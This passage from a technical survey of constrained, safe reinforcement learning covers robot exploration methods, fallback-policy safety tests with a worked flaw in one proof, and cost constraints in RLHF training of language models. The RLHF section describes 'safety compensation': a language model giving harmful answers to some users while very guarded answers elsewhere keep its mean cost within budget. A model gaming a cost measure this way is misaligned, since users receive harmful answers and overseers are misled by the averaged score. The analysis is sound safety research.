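In the middle-route example, the robot abandoned the short route while its error $b$ was 0.2. If $b$ is used as the uncertainty of a short trip and the threshold is 0.02, the robot has to take the short route on at least 10% of trips, which temporarily reduces its reward from 6.0 to 5.9. These trips reduce $b$, and once it is below 0.1, the short route uses the budget better than the middle route, even without the requirement. Exploration ends when $b$ reaches about 0.056, and the robot earns about 6.16. With a threshold of 0.05, no safe policy would meet the requirement once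 $b$ fell below 0.17, so the robot would stop exploring too early and return to the middle route permanently.

The theorem sets the threshold at

$$u_n = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G_{\max} H \beta_n},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost of a step. Multiplying $u_n$ by the constant from the uncertainty penalty gives $\varepsilon/2$. When exploration ends, the estimated reward of every certified policy is therefore within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true reward, and the certified policy with the highest estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

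This comparison covers only policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe policies along a continuous path of policies whose costs stay somewhat below the budget, so it excludes better policies that can be reached only through unsafe ones. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, SBSRL stays within the budget in every episode and stops after finitely many episodes, provided the information gain grows slowly enough. As with ActSafe, the theorem bounds only the final policy's shortfall, although SBSRL pursues reward while it explores.

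### SBSRL in simulation and on a race car

On the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL with Gaussian processes stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent three and five episodes only exploring. Each result comes from five runs.

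These simulations don't follow the theorem exactly. The main runs drew the outcome of each step independently instead of following one sampled function through an episode. The planner also enforced the constraints with fixed penalties, and the exploration threshold was chosen by experiment. In a separate comparison, the theorem's sampling scheme, still with 30 samples, earned similar rewards with no violations. A third scheme, which drew new functions from the updated model in every episode, had small violations on the cart task.

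The ensemble version drove a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller ran at 60 Hz, with delays in steering and measurement, so the agent's input combined several past measurements and actions into 45 numbers. Cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 steps of real driving to train the networks. In each of three runs of 75 further episodes, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and kept the cost within the budget. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

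Vignola and colleagues also tested the ensemble version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training. MBPO, the model-based method it builds on, has no added pessimism and exceeded the budget on some tasks. On the cart task, five networks were enough, and adding more increased the safety margin but slightly reduced reward. These results are good evidence that checking every network is safer than checking their average. They don't show that the predictions of five networks would differ in a situation unlike any in the initial data.

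### Planning against an opponent

So far the dynamics have been unknown but fixed. But a car merging into traffic faces drivers who react to it, for example by speeding up to close a gap. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) represents such influences as an adversary whose action affects the next state along with the agent's. The agent has to maximise the reward it gets against the worst adversary, and meet the constraint whatever the adversary does.

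These can be two different adversaries, which is why a Lagrangian method fails. Suppose a second robot in the warehouse can either block the short route or cut across it. If it blocks the route, the route earns 6 without collisions. If it cuts across, the route earns 10 with a collision on half of the trips. When the penalty per collision is below 8, blocking gives the lower penalised reward, so an adversary that minimises the penalised reward will always block. Always taking the short route then looks safe because there are no collisions, although an adversary that cuts across would raise that policy's expected cost to 0.5.

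Ganguly and colleagues penalize only the excess over the budget, as CPD-PO does. If no adversary can push a policy over the budget, the penalty is zero and the adversary can only reduce the reward. If some adversary can, a large penalty makes the policy unattractive. The penalty per unit of excess has to be very large for the solution to be accurate. In the warehouse example, the right answer is to take the short route 40% of the time. A penalty of 100 gives 43.5%, and 1,000 gives 40.3%.

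Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, assumes a calibrated model and handles uncertainty with the imaginary control $\eta$ described above. In each episode it chooses the agent's policy with optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, and then chooses an adversary with pessimistic ones. Because the agent's own safety estimate is optimistic, zero violation is out of reach. The guarantee is that regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, with no cancellation between episodes, if the model is easy enough to learn. Both bounds contain the factor

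$$(\beta_K C)^H \sqrt{K\,\Gamma_K},$$

where $C$ reflects how quickly the dynamics and policies can change from state to state. If $\beta_K C$ is 6, the first part is about 60 million for 10 steps and nearly 4 quadrillion for 20. The violation bound also counts only violations against the adversaries that the algorithm chose during training, which may not be the worst ones.

The experiments used neural ensembles, so calibration was an assumption there too. On a cart-and-pole task with a cost limit of 30, RHC-UCRL stayed below the limit and approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. The same kind of algorithm without a constraint exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. On a pendulum, the unconstrained algorithm got more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. The unconstrained algorithm was the only baseline, so the results show that the constraint has an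 effect but not how RHC-UCRL compares with other safe methods.

### Limiting exploration without a model

COX-Q, from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), estimates the distributions of future reward and cost directly, without learning the dynamics. It explores optimistically and limits the cost of exploring by automatically adjusting the size of its exploratory steps. Because it is off-policy, it can learn from data that a different policy collected, so the policy that gathers data can take more risk than the final policy.

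On the Safe Velocity benchmark, where simulated robots must move without exceeding a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the budget, most reliably in the middle and late stages of training. The cost of the policy under test soon fell almost to zero. The other off-policy methods exceeded the budget during training on at least one task, and the on-policy methods needed more data. These results are measured averages, and COX-Q can't certify a policy before running it the way ActSafe and SBSRL do, because it has no set of plausible models. Its control of cost was weakest early in training, when such a check matters most.

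## Planning around a fallback policy

ActSafe and SBSRL check before an episode begins whether a whole policy is safe enough to run, whereas SOOPER (Wendl et al., ICLR 2026) checks at every step. The agent follows its learned policy as long as a known safe policy could still take over and finish the episode within the budget. Once a proposed action would make that impossible, the safe policy takes control.

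The learned policy therefore doesn't have to be safe by itself. The agent can train it in a learned model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the fallback policy handles its mistakes in the real environment. SAILR also switches to a backup policy, but its test for switching, unlike SOOPER's, leaves out the cost the agent has already incurred in the episode.

### Learned policies as fallbacks

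SAILR's backup policy can be as simple as braking. Wendl and colleagues instead use a policy that already performs the task, though cautiously and not very well. It takes over in an emergency and is also the agent's starting point for learning.

One way to obtain the fallback policy uses a simulator and a limit $u(s,a)$ on how far its predictions can be from reality. The initial plausible models are all those within $u$ of the simulator, and the fallback has to meet the budget in all of them. For most of the simulated tasks, an existing method called SPiDR trained the fallback in many versions of a simulator that differed in pole length, friction or motor strength. SPiDR adds to the cost where these versions predict different next states, so the policy learns to avoid those situations.

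The second way is to fit a model to recorded data and train a policy inside it, penalising actions whose outcomes the model can't predict well. The policy then tends to stay close to what the data cover.

In the simulated race car task, the training simulator ignored the interaction between the tyres and the ground, so $u$ would have to be large enough to account for a skid. The theory assumes a valid limit and includes no method for finding one.

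A fallback policy trained on a similar task can speed up learning considerably. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one used to train its fallback. SOOPER, which used the trained fallback, learned faster than SAILR, which used a braking backup, although both started from the same trained policy. Two versions that learned from scratch, one with the trained fallback and one with the brake, did not converge within 200 episodes. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with a competent policy, and a smaller part from falling back to one.

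### The test at each step

Let $\pi_0$ be the fallback policy, and number the steps from 0. When the learned policy proposes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent takes it only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The first term, $c_{<t}$, is the discounted cost that the agent has incurred before step $t$. The second term contains $\bar Q_c(s,a)$, a high estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the fallback from then on. The agent calculates $\bar Q_c$ in its average model, adding the uncertainty penalty from the previous section to the cost of every step. If the sum of the two terms is $d$ or more, the fallback acts instead.

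The warehouse robot makes two trips per episode, with a budget of 1 expected collision, no discounting and the long route as its fallback. Taking the short route first passes the test, because its expected cost is 0.5 and the fallback would add nothing on the second trip. If the robot has a collision on the first trip, a second short trip would bring the sum to 1.5 and fail the test. Otherwise, the sum is again 0.5 and the robot may take the short route again.

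The test evaluates an action as if the fallback took over afterwards, even if the learned policy would do much better. Suppose a different route has two halves, and a skilled policy has an expected cost of 0.1 on each. From the halfway point, the fallback has an expected cost of 0.6. With a budget of 0.6, the first half fails the test because $0.1 + 0.6$ exceeds it, although the skilled policy could complete the route at an expected cost of 0.2. A fallback that is good only near the start can therefore keep the agent from moving far from the start.

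### A planning problem that ends where the test fails

SOOPER trains its policy in an auxiliary planning problem that has no constraint. Imagined episodes follow the learned model until the policy proposes an action that fails the test. The episode then ends, and the reward is a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that state:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } c_{<t}+\gamma^t\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,\\ \underline V_r(s_t) & \text{otherwise, and the episode ends.}\end{cases}$$

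$\underline V_r(s)$ is the lowest total reward the fallback could earn from state $s$ under any plausible model. After termination, all rewards are zero.

The final reward replaces the penalties that other early-termination methods need. With a budget of 1, taking the short route first is worth 17 on average to the two-trip robot, as in the Sauté RL example. If the designer instead set a fixed penalty of −10 for triggering the fallback, taking the short route first would appear to be worth $10 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 10$. The robot would therefore take the long route first and the short route second, which earns 14 and never triggers the fallback. It would give up 3 units of reward on average to avoid a fallback that does no harm.

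Because $\underline V_r$ is a low estimate, the planning problem never overestimates the value of handing control to the fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that the policy, when run with the test in the real environment, earns at least as much reward as it would in the planning problem under the true dynamics.

The planning problem isn't a Markov decision process on the original states, because the point of termination depends on past cost.

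Sauté RL's remaining budget solves this. Subtracting $c_{<t}$ from both sides of the test and dividing by $\gamma^t$ gives

$$\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < z_t, \qquad z_t = \frac{d - c_{<t}}{\gamma^t}.$$

This $z_t$ follows the same update rule as in Sauté RL, so the pair $(s,z)$ contains all the information needed for planning, and the agent doesn't have to record the step number separately. Wendl and colleagues write the learned policy as a function of $s$ alone, but any guarantee that the planner finds the best policy requires using $(s,z)$ as the state.

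### One bonus for exploration and expansion

An agent that only maximised $\tilde r$ could settle on a mediocre policy because its model was too uncertain to approve anything better. ActSafe deals with this by exploring without regard to reward at first. SOOPER adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward, so that the agent explores while it learns the task:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + \big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

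The $\lambda_{\text{explore}}$ part is ordinary optimism about reward, and the other part encourages expansion. When the agent visits an uncertain region, $\sigma_n$ shrinks there, which lowers the penalty inside $\bar Q_c$ and lets more actions pass the test. Both parts depend on the same uncertainty, so a single planning problem covers exploration, expansion and the task itself.

The square root makes the expansion bonus fade more slowly over an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor at step 500 is 0.081, compared with 0.0066 for ordinary discounting. The proof in the appendix uses ordinary discounting for both parts, so it covers a slightly different objective from the one in the paper's body.

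A bonus can't by itself produce data on an action that the test rejects. Suppose the robot estimates the collision probability on the short route at 0.5, with an error of 0.2, so the pessimistic cost is 0.7. With a budget of 0.6, the test always rejects the short route, and if the fallback always takes the long route, the error never shrinks. OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid this problem by taking the short route in a small share of episodes, but SOOPER's test applies to the proposed action no matter how rarely the policy proposes it.

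In continuous systems, the agent can often learn about a rejected action from a similar one that passes the test, such as driving the same route more slowly. The regret proof instead assumes that the fallback policy chooses its actions from a bell-shaped distribution that gives every possible action some probability, so the fallback itself occasionally tries actions that the test rejects.

### The safety proof, premise by premise

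Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof has four premises:

1. The model is well calibrated, so the true dynamics are among the plausible models in every episode.
2. The fallback meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the outset. Data can only remove models from this set, so the premise remains true as the agent learns.
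3. The uncertainty penalty is large enough that $\bar Q_c(s,a)$ is at least the true expected cost of taking $a$ and then following the fallback.
4. Once the fallback takes over, it stays in control for the rest of the episode.

The first two are assumptions about the engineer's prior knowledge, and the third follows from calibration by the argument in the previous section. The fourth appears in the proof but not in the printed algorithm, which repeats the test at every step and can return control to the learned policy. A programmer who wants to match the proof should make the handover permanent.

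These premises imply that whenever the agent takes an action of its own, the expected total cost would be below $d$ if the fallback took over at the next step. The expectation averages over every possible outcome of that action.

The proof then has two cases. If the fallback takes over at step $t$, the bound from step $t-1$ implies that the expected cost is below $d$. If the fallback never takes over, the cost so far has passed the test at every step, so the total can't exceed $d$.

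The first case contains a gap. The bound from step $t-1$ averages over good and bad outcomes of the last accepted action, but the fallback often takes over because the outcome was bad. After a good outcome, the learned policy may keep control and take another risk. The average would be valid if the handover always happened at a fixed step, but here the step depends on random outcomes.

### Two trips with a budget of 0.6

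The following check of the safety proof is this reference's own calculation, not the paper's. In this example, the two-trip robot has a budget of 0.6 expected collisions and the long route as its fallback. The dynamics are known exactly, so there is no uncertainty penalty and $\bar Q_c$ is the true expected cost.

A short first trip passes the test because 0.5 is below 0.6. If the robot doesn't collide with anything, its cost so far is zero, and a second short trip passes for the same reason. If it collides, its cost so far is 1, and the fallback takes over.

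| First trip | Probability | Second trip | Expected total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50% | long route (fallback) | 1 |
| No collision | 50% | short route | 0.5 |

The average cost is 0.75, which is 0.15 over the budget, even though every decision passed the test. For the episodes where the fallback takes over, the proof uses an expected cost of 0.5, the average over both outcomes of the first trip. But the robot has already had a collision in those episodes, so their actual cost is 1.

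This policy earns 17, more than any other policy the test allows, so the planning problem also steers the robot towards it. Sauté RL found the same policy for a robot that must never have two collisions in an episode. The policy is right for that constraint, but it doesn't satisfy a limit of 0.6 on the average.

The result doesn't depend on simplifications in the example. The paper's theory uses endless, discounted episodes. If the two trips are the first two steps of an episode and later steps have zero cost, the expected cost is $0.5 + 0.25\gamma$, which is 0.7475 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise and costs that vary continuously. Both conditions can hold for a robot whose random sideways drift determines whether it hits a shelf, if the cost rises steeply but continuously from 0 to 1 at the shelf's edge. The long route has an expected cost no higher than that of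 any alternative from any state, as the paper requires of a fallback. Making the handover to the fallback permanent changes nothing, because the fallback acts only on the last trip.

A version of the paper revised in May 2026 or later specifies that the test uses the actual cost so far and that the handover is permanent, but it still contains the step that fails here.

The violation can be much larger when risks are small and frequent. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 short trips per episode, each with a 1% chance of a collision, and the budget is 0.02 collisions per episode. Every trip passes the test until the first collision, because 0.01 is below 0.02. The robot is therefore almost certain to have one collision per episode, about fifty times the budget.

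The test does provide some protection, because the agent takes its own action only when its cost so far is below $d$. The expected cost can exceed the budget by at most the cost of the last accepted action plus the fallback's expected cost from wherever that action leads. This excess is small if each step adds little cost compared with the budget and the fallback can recover from any state the agent reaches. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bound from step $t-1$ is the actual cost of falling back at step $t$, and the proof is valid.

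### Charging each departure to the budget

A different way of counting would close the gap. Let $V_c(s)$ be the fallback's expected cost from state $s$, and let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking $a$ first and then following the fallback. Each time the agent takes an action of its own, it adds

$$\gamma^t\big(Q_c(s_t,a_t) - V_c(s_t)\big)$$

to the expected cost of the episode, compared with handing over immediately. The expected cost of the whole episode is exactly the fallback's cost from the start plus the average sum of these additions. If the agent keeps a running total and hands over permanently before the total exceeds the safety gap $d - V_c(s_0)$, its expected cost stays within the budget.

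The two-trip robot's first short trip adds 0.5 to the total. A second would bring it to 1.0, so the robot may take the short route only once. Completing the first trip safely doesn't restore any of the budget, because the risk counts whatever the outcome.

| Rule with a budget of 0.6 | Average reward | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Long route twice | 8 | 0 |
| Charge each departure | 14 | 0.5 |
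| Best policy within the budget | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| SOOPER's test | 17 | 0.75 |

SAILR's guarantee adds up the extra risk of each action in a similar way, so its bound grows with episode length. With a learned model, the agent would need to use a high estimate of each action's extra risk, so uncertainty would use up the budget faster. Counting each departure from the fallback policy against the budget would therefore make the agent more cautious than SOOPER, especially in long episodes with many small risks.

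### The regret bound

The regret theorem of Wendl and colleagues concerns performance during learning. Over $N$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain from the previous section. Its index is $N \log N$ because the theory cuts off each episode after a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the episode number. With $\gamma = 0.99$, episode 100 runs for about 458 steps.

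Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, which covers the final policy, this bound also limits the loss during learning. Wendl and colleagues obtain it by splitting each episode's loss into two parts. The first is the reward that the best policy would lose if the agent ran it under the test, because an uncertain model triggers the fallback too often. The second is the loss from not yet having found the best policy in the planning problem. Both parts shrink as model uncertainty falls.

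The exponent on $\Gamma$ is large because the proof applies the pessimism several times. The confidence multiplier $\beta_N$ grows like $\sqrt{\Gamma}$, and the proof multiplies the agent's accumulated uncertainty by a factor that grows like $\beta_N^6$, or $\Gamma^3$. The accumulated uncertainty grows like $\sqrt{N\Gamma}$, so the product grows like $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$.

The regret bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes $N$ only if the information gain $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. If $\Gamma$ is proportional to $N^{0.1}$, the bound is $N^{0.85}$ and the average loss per episode still shrinks, but if $\Gamma$ is proportional to $N^{0.2}$, the bound is $N^{1.2}$ and no longer guarantees this. The squared-exponential kernel meets the condition because its information gain grows like a power of $\ln N$, but kernels for rougher functions may not.

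Even if $\Gamma$ grew only like $(\ln N)^2$ and all other constants were 1, the bound would become informative only after more than $10^{24}$ episodes, when $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ falls below $N$.

One constant in the regret bound comes from the assumption that the fallback tries every action. The proof multiplies uncertainty by a factor that grows exponentially as the fallback becomes more consistent, and the bound contains the square of this factor. For a car with two controls, steering and throttle, each between −1 and 1, the factor is at least about 3.5 million even if the fallback drives very erratically, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its actions. The fallback also has to meet the budget with these random actions included.

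The regret proof has a gap similar to the one in the safety proof. The proof requires the best policy to stay below the budget by some margin after every possible history. Wendl and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the best policy's average cost is strictly below the budget, but a policy can be under budget on average and far over it after an unlucky history.

The two-trip robot with a budget of 1 illustrates the consequence, again by this reference's own calculation. Taking the short route twice earns 20 at an expected cost of 1, and a policy that takes it almost every time can earn arbitrarily close to 20 while staying strictly within the budget. SOOPER's test triggers the fallback after every first-trip collision, so the robot earns 17. It loses about 3 per episode however well it knows the dynamics, so its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes.

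For any budget above 0.5 and up to 1, the test allows the same policy, which has an expected cost of 0.75. It therefore exceeds budgets below 0.75 and leaves part of any larger budget unused. In the original one-trip example with a budget of 0.2, a short trip has an expected cost of 0.5 and always fails the test. Like SAILR, SOOPER can't produce the 40% mixture, so the robot earns 4 in every episode instead of averaging 6.4.

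The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. When this assumption fails, as on the route with two halves, Wendl and colleagues expect the agent to converge only to the best policy that always leaves the fallback able to recover within the budget.

### Simulated tasks and images

The practical version of SOOPER models the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks and also learns the reward and cost functions. In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies under altered dynamics and then let the agents continue learning under the true ones. The five tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot, walking with a humanoid, moving a point robot to goals among hazards, and driving a simulated race car around obstacles.

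The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, all starting from the same trained policy. Each result came from five runs, and each measurement of reward and cost was normally an average over 128 episodes. SOOPER's highest measured cost stayed within the budget on every task. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the constraint.

This comparison used the largest cost recorded at any point in training, a stricter standard than the cost of the final policy. It still measures averages, as a limit on expected cost requires. The results don't contradict the two-trip example, because cost in most of these tasks builds up over many steps, such as each step that the point robot spends in a hazard zone. The test can therefore intervene after the agent has used only part of the budget. A task in which one rare accident costs more than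 the whole budget would test the safety argument harder.

With camera images as input, SOOPER also stayed within the budget on the cart-and-pole task and came close to the best possible reward. The input was three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. An image encoder from the fallback policy's training turned them into a short list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicted how those numbers would change.

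In another experiment, the fallback was a policy trained offline on two million recorded steps of the point robot, with an uncertainty penalty. It met the constraint and performed reasonably well. SOOPER improved on it without exceeding the budget and earned more reward than the three other methods, which started from the same policy.

### A real race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car like the one in the SBSRL experiments. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. As before, the cost of hitting a tyre depended on kinetic energy. Leaving the arena also had a cost.

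The fallback policy came from a physics simulator, and SOOPER then learned on the real car. Averaged over five runs, SOOPER's reward at the end of training was about twice the fallback's, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The simulator doesn't reproduce the real car exactly, so this test is more convincing than a comparison between two simulators.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a fallback trained on roughly ten minutes (25,000 steps) of real driving data, which the simulator-trained policy had collected. SOOPER again improved on its fallback and stayed within the budget in five runs. Someone without a good simulator could use this approach, but would still need a reasonably safe way to collect the first data.

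### Which parts matter

On the cart-and-pole and simulated race car tasks, Wendl and colleagues removed the termination from the planning problem. The agent then received no signal in training that an action would trigger the fallback, and its costs remained high. With termination, costs fell, and the agent needed the fallback less often as it learned.

One variant of SOOPER kept the online test but replaced the planning problem with CRPO, which learns directly from imagined costs. This variant also learned safely, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER and earned less reward on every task. The test seems to provide most of the protection during an episode, while the terminating planning problem teaches the agent to perform well under that test. SOOPER's extra steps didn't noticeably slow training compared with other model-based methods.

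The strength of the uncertainty penalty was adjustable in the experiments. On the cart-and-pole task, larger values consistently kept the agent within the budget with little loss of reward, and smaller values allowed higher reward. SOOPER was also fairly insensitive to how cautious its fallback was. On the harder point-robot task, three fallbacks trained for different gaps between simulator and reality all led to near-optimal policies within the budget.

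Another experiment added uniform random noise to the agent's actions, which violates the theory's assumption of Gaussian noise in the next state. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the noise reached 0.25 in either direction. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks without losing performance, even though the fallbacks had been trained without this noise. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to the fallbacks being conservative enough to remain safe under the noise.

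The exploration bonus needed more careful tuning. On the cart-and-pole task, regret was lowest at an intermediate weight. The agent failed to enlarge its safe region when the weight was small, and spent too many episodes on uncertain actions that earned little reward when it was large. The weight mattered less in longer runs because the agent had more episodes to recover the early loss.

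## Cost constraints in the training of language models

Engineers train a second model to score how harmful a chatbot's answer is, because no sensor can measure this the way a race car's sensors can measure the energy lost in a collision. The constrained problem then has the same form as before. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). An episode is one complete answer, and the reward and cost usually arrive after its last token.

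A harmful answer does little damage in training if only a scoring program or a paid annotator reads it. Most work on cost constraints for language models therefore aims for a safe final policy and doesn't try to keep the cost within the budget during learning.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to score highly on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators ranked answers to the same prompt on each, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements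 and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $C(x,y)$. Training fits the scores to the rankings through

$$\Pr(y \text{ is more harmful than } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(x,y) - C(x,y'))}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the rankings equally well, and a budget on such scores would be meaningless. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point, adding a term to the training objective that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

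They first wrote the constraint as a limit of zero on the cost of every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the mean:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d.$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the language model to increase the reward minus the cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The second adjusts the multiplier by dual ascent, using a moving average of recent costs.

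Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and collected new annotations in each round. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model considerably more helpful than the original.

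That fall is due to the new data and added prompts as well as the constraint. A better test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results.

### Later versions of the method

Later papers still use the constrained objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained RLHF problem and uses a cost model from the same project. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images as input. It divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 9, the reward has a tenth of the total weight and the cost has the rest.

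*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. For the warehouse robot no fixed price worked, but RLHF normally includes a further term that charges the model for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With strength $\beta$, the best policy for a given price is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

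As $\lambda$ rises, high-cost answers become gradually less likely, much as the entropy term smoothed the robot's choice of route. If some policy can keep its cost strictly below the budget, there is a fixed value of $\lambda$ at which the best policy also solves the constrained problem. The designer still has to find that value, and the seven weights Dai and colleagues tried may not have included it.

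*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model's weights frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. The paper also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the preference data.

### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on mean cost lets a safe answer to one user offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the mean is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

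This is the difference between signed and positive violation again, but learned scores make it worse. Costs in the warehouse are never negative, but safe answers have negative scores. If safe answers score −10 and harmful ones score 5, a model could give harmful answers to two thirds of prompts and still meet a budget of zero. The model can also offset harmful answers by becoming more guarded on prompts where it was already safe.

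Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, penalises only the excess of each answer:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big],$$

together with the usual charge for leaving the reference policy. In each batch, the algorithm trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. After the batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average excess. It never falls, because an average excess can't be negative, so the designer sets a maximum.

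The experiments used two small models and counted an answer as safe if its cost was zero or less:

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | supervised only | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
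| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's Llama model had an average cost of almost −7, yet nearly a quarter of its answers had costs above zero, so a negative average does not guarantee that individual answers stay below zero. RePO improved both safety measures without reducing either model's helpfulness, as scored by the reward model. The Llama results are better evidence for penalising the excess because Peng and colleagues trained those models themselves, whereas the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF was a published model with its own training history.

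The cost-model percentages are probably too favourable, since RePO was trained against the same cost model that later evaluated it. The GPT-4 evaluation used mostly different prompts, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable, but they also rank the methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF scored higher than SACPO, a method without reinforcement learning, under the cost model (91% to 81%), but lower under GPT-4 (51% to 60%).

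### Pessimism and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add pessimism about cost to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set.
2. It trains the language model with a Lagrange multiplier, but applies the limit $\tau$ to the mean cost plus a margin, $K(\delta)$ times the standard deviation of the costs.
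3. It generates answers to the $m$ held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on their mean cost, $\bar C + t\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 10, there are 4,000 held-out prompts, and $\delta = 0.1$. The margin in the test is then about 0.2, so a model passes a limit of zero if its mean cost is about −0.2 or lower. The margin in training is much larger, because it allows for small batches and for the many candidate models that training produces. With batches of 64 and the scaling Chittepu and colleagues chose, it is about 6.9. HC-RLHF therefore trains models toward a far lower mean cost than Safe RLHF does at the same limit, which may explain much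 of its advantage in their comparisons. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

The theorem guarantees that the method returns a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. It assumes that the average of the held-out scores is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of prompts. The test as printed compares the bound on the raw scores with zero, so for any other limit $\tau$, a programmer has to subtract $\tau$ from each score first. The guarantee covers only a single test. If engineers tried ten models that were all slightly over the limit, each on fresh prompts and with $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 65%.

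In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, no returned model was unsafe by the cost model's scores. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models.

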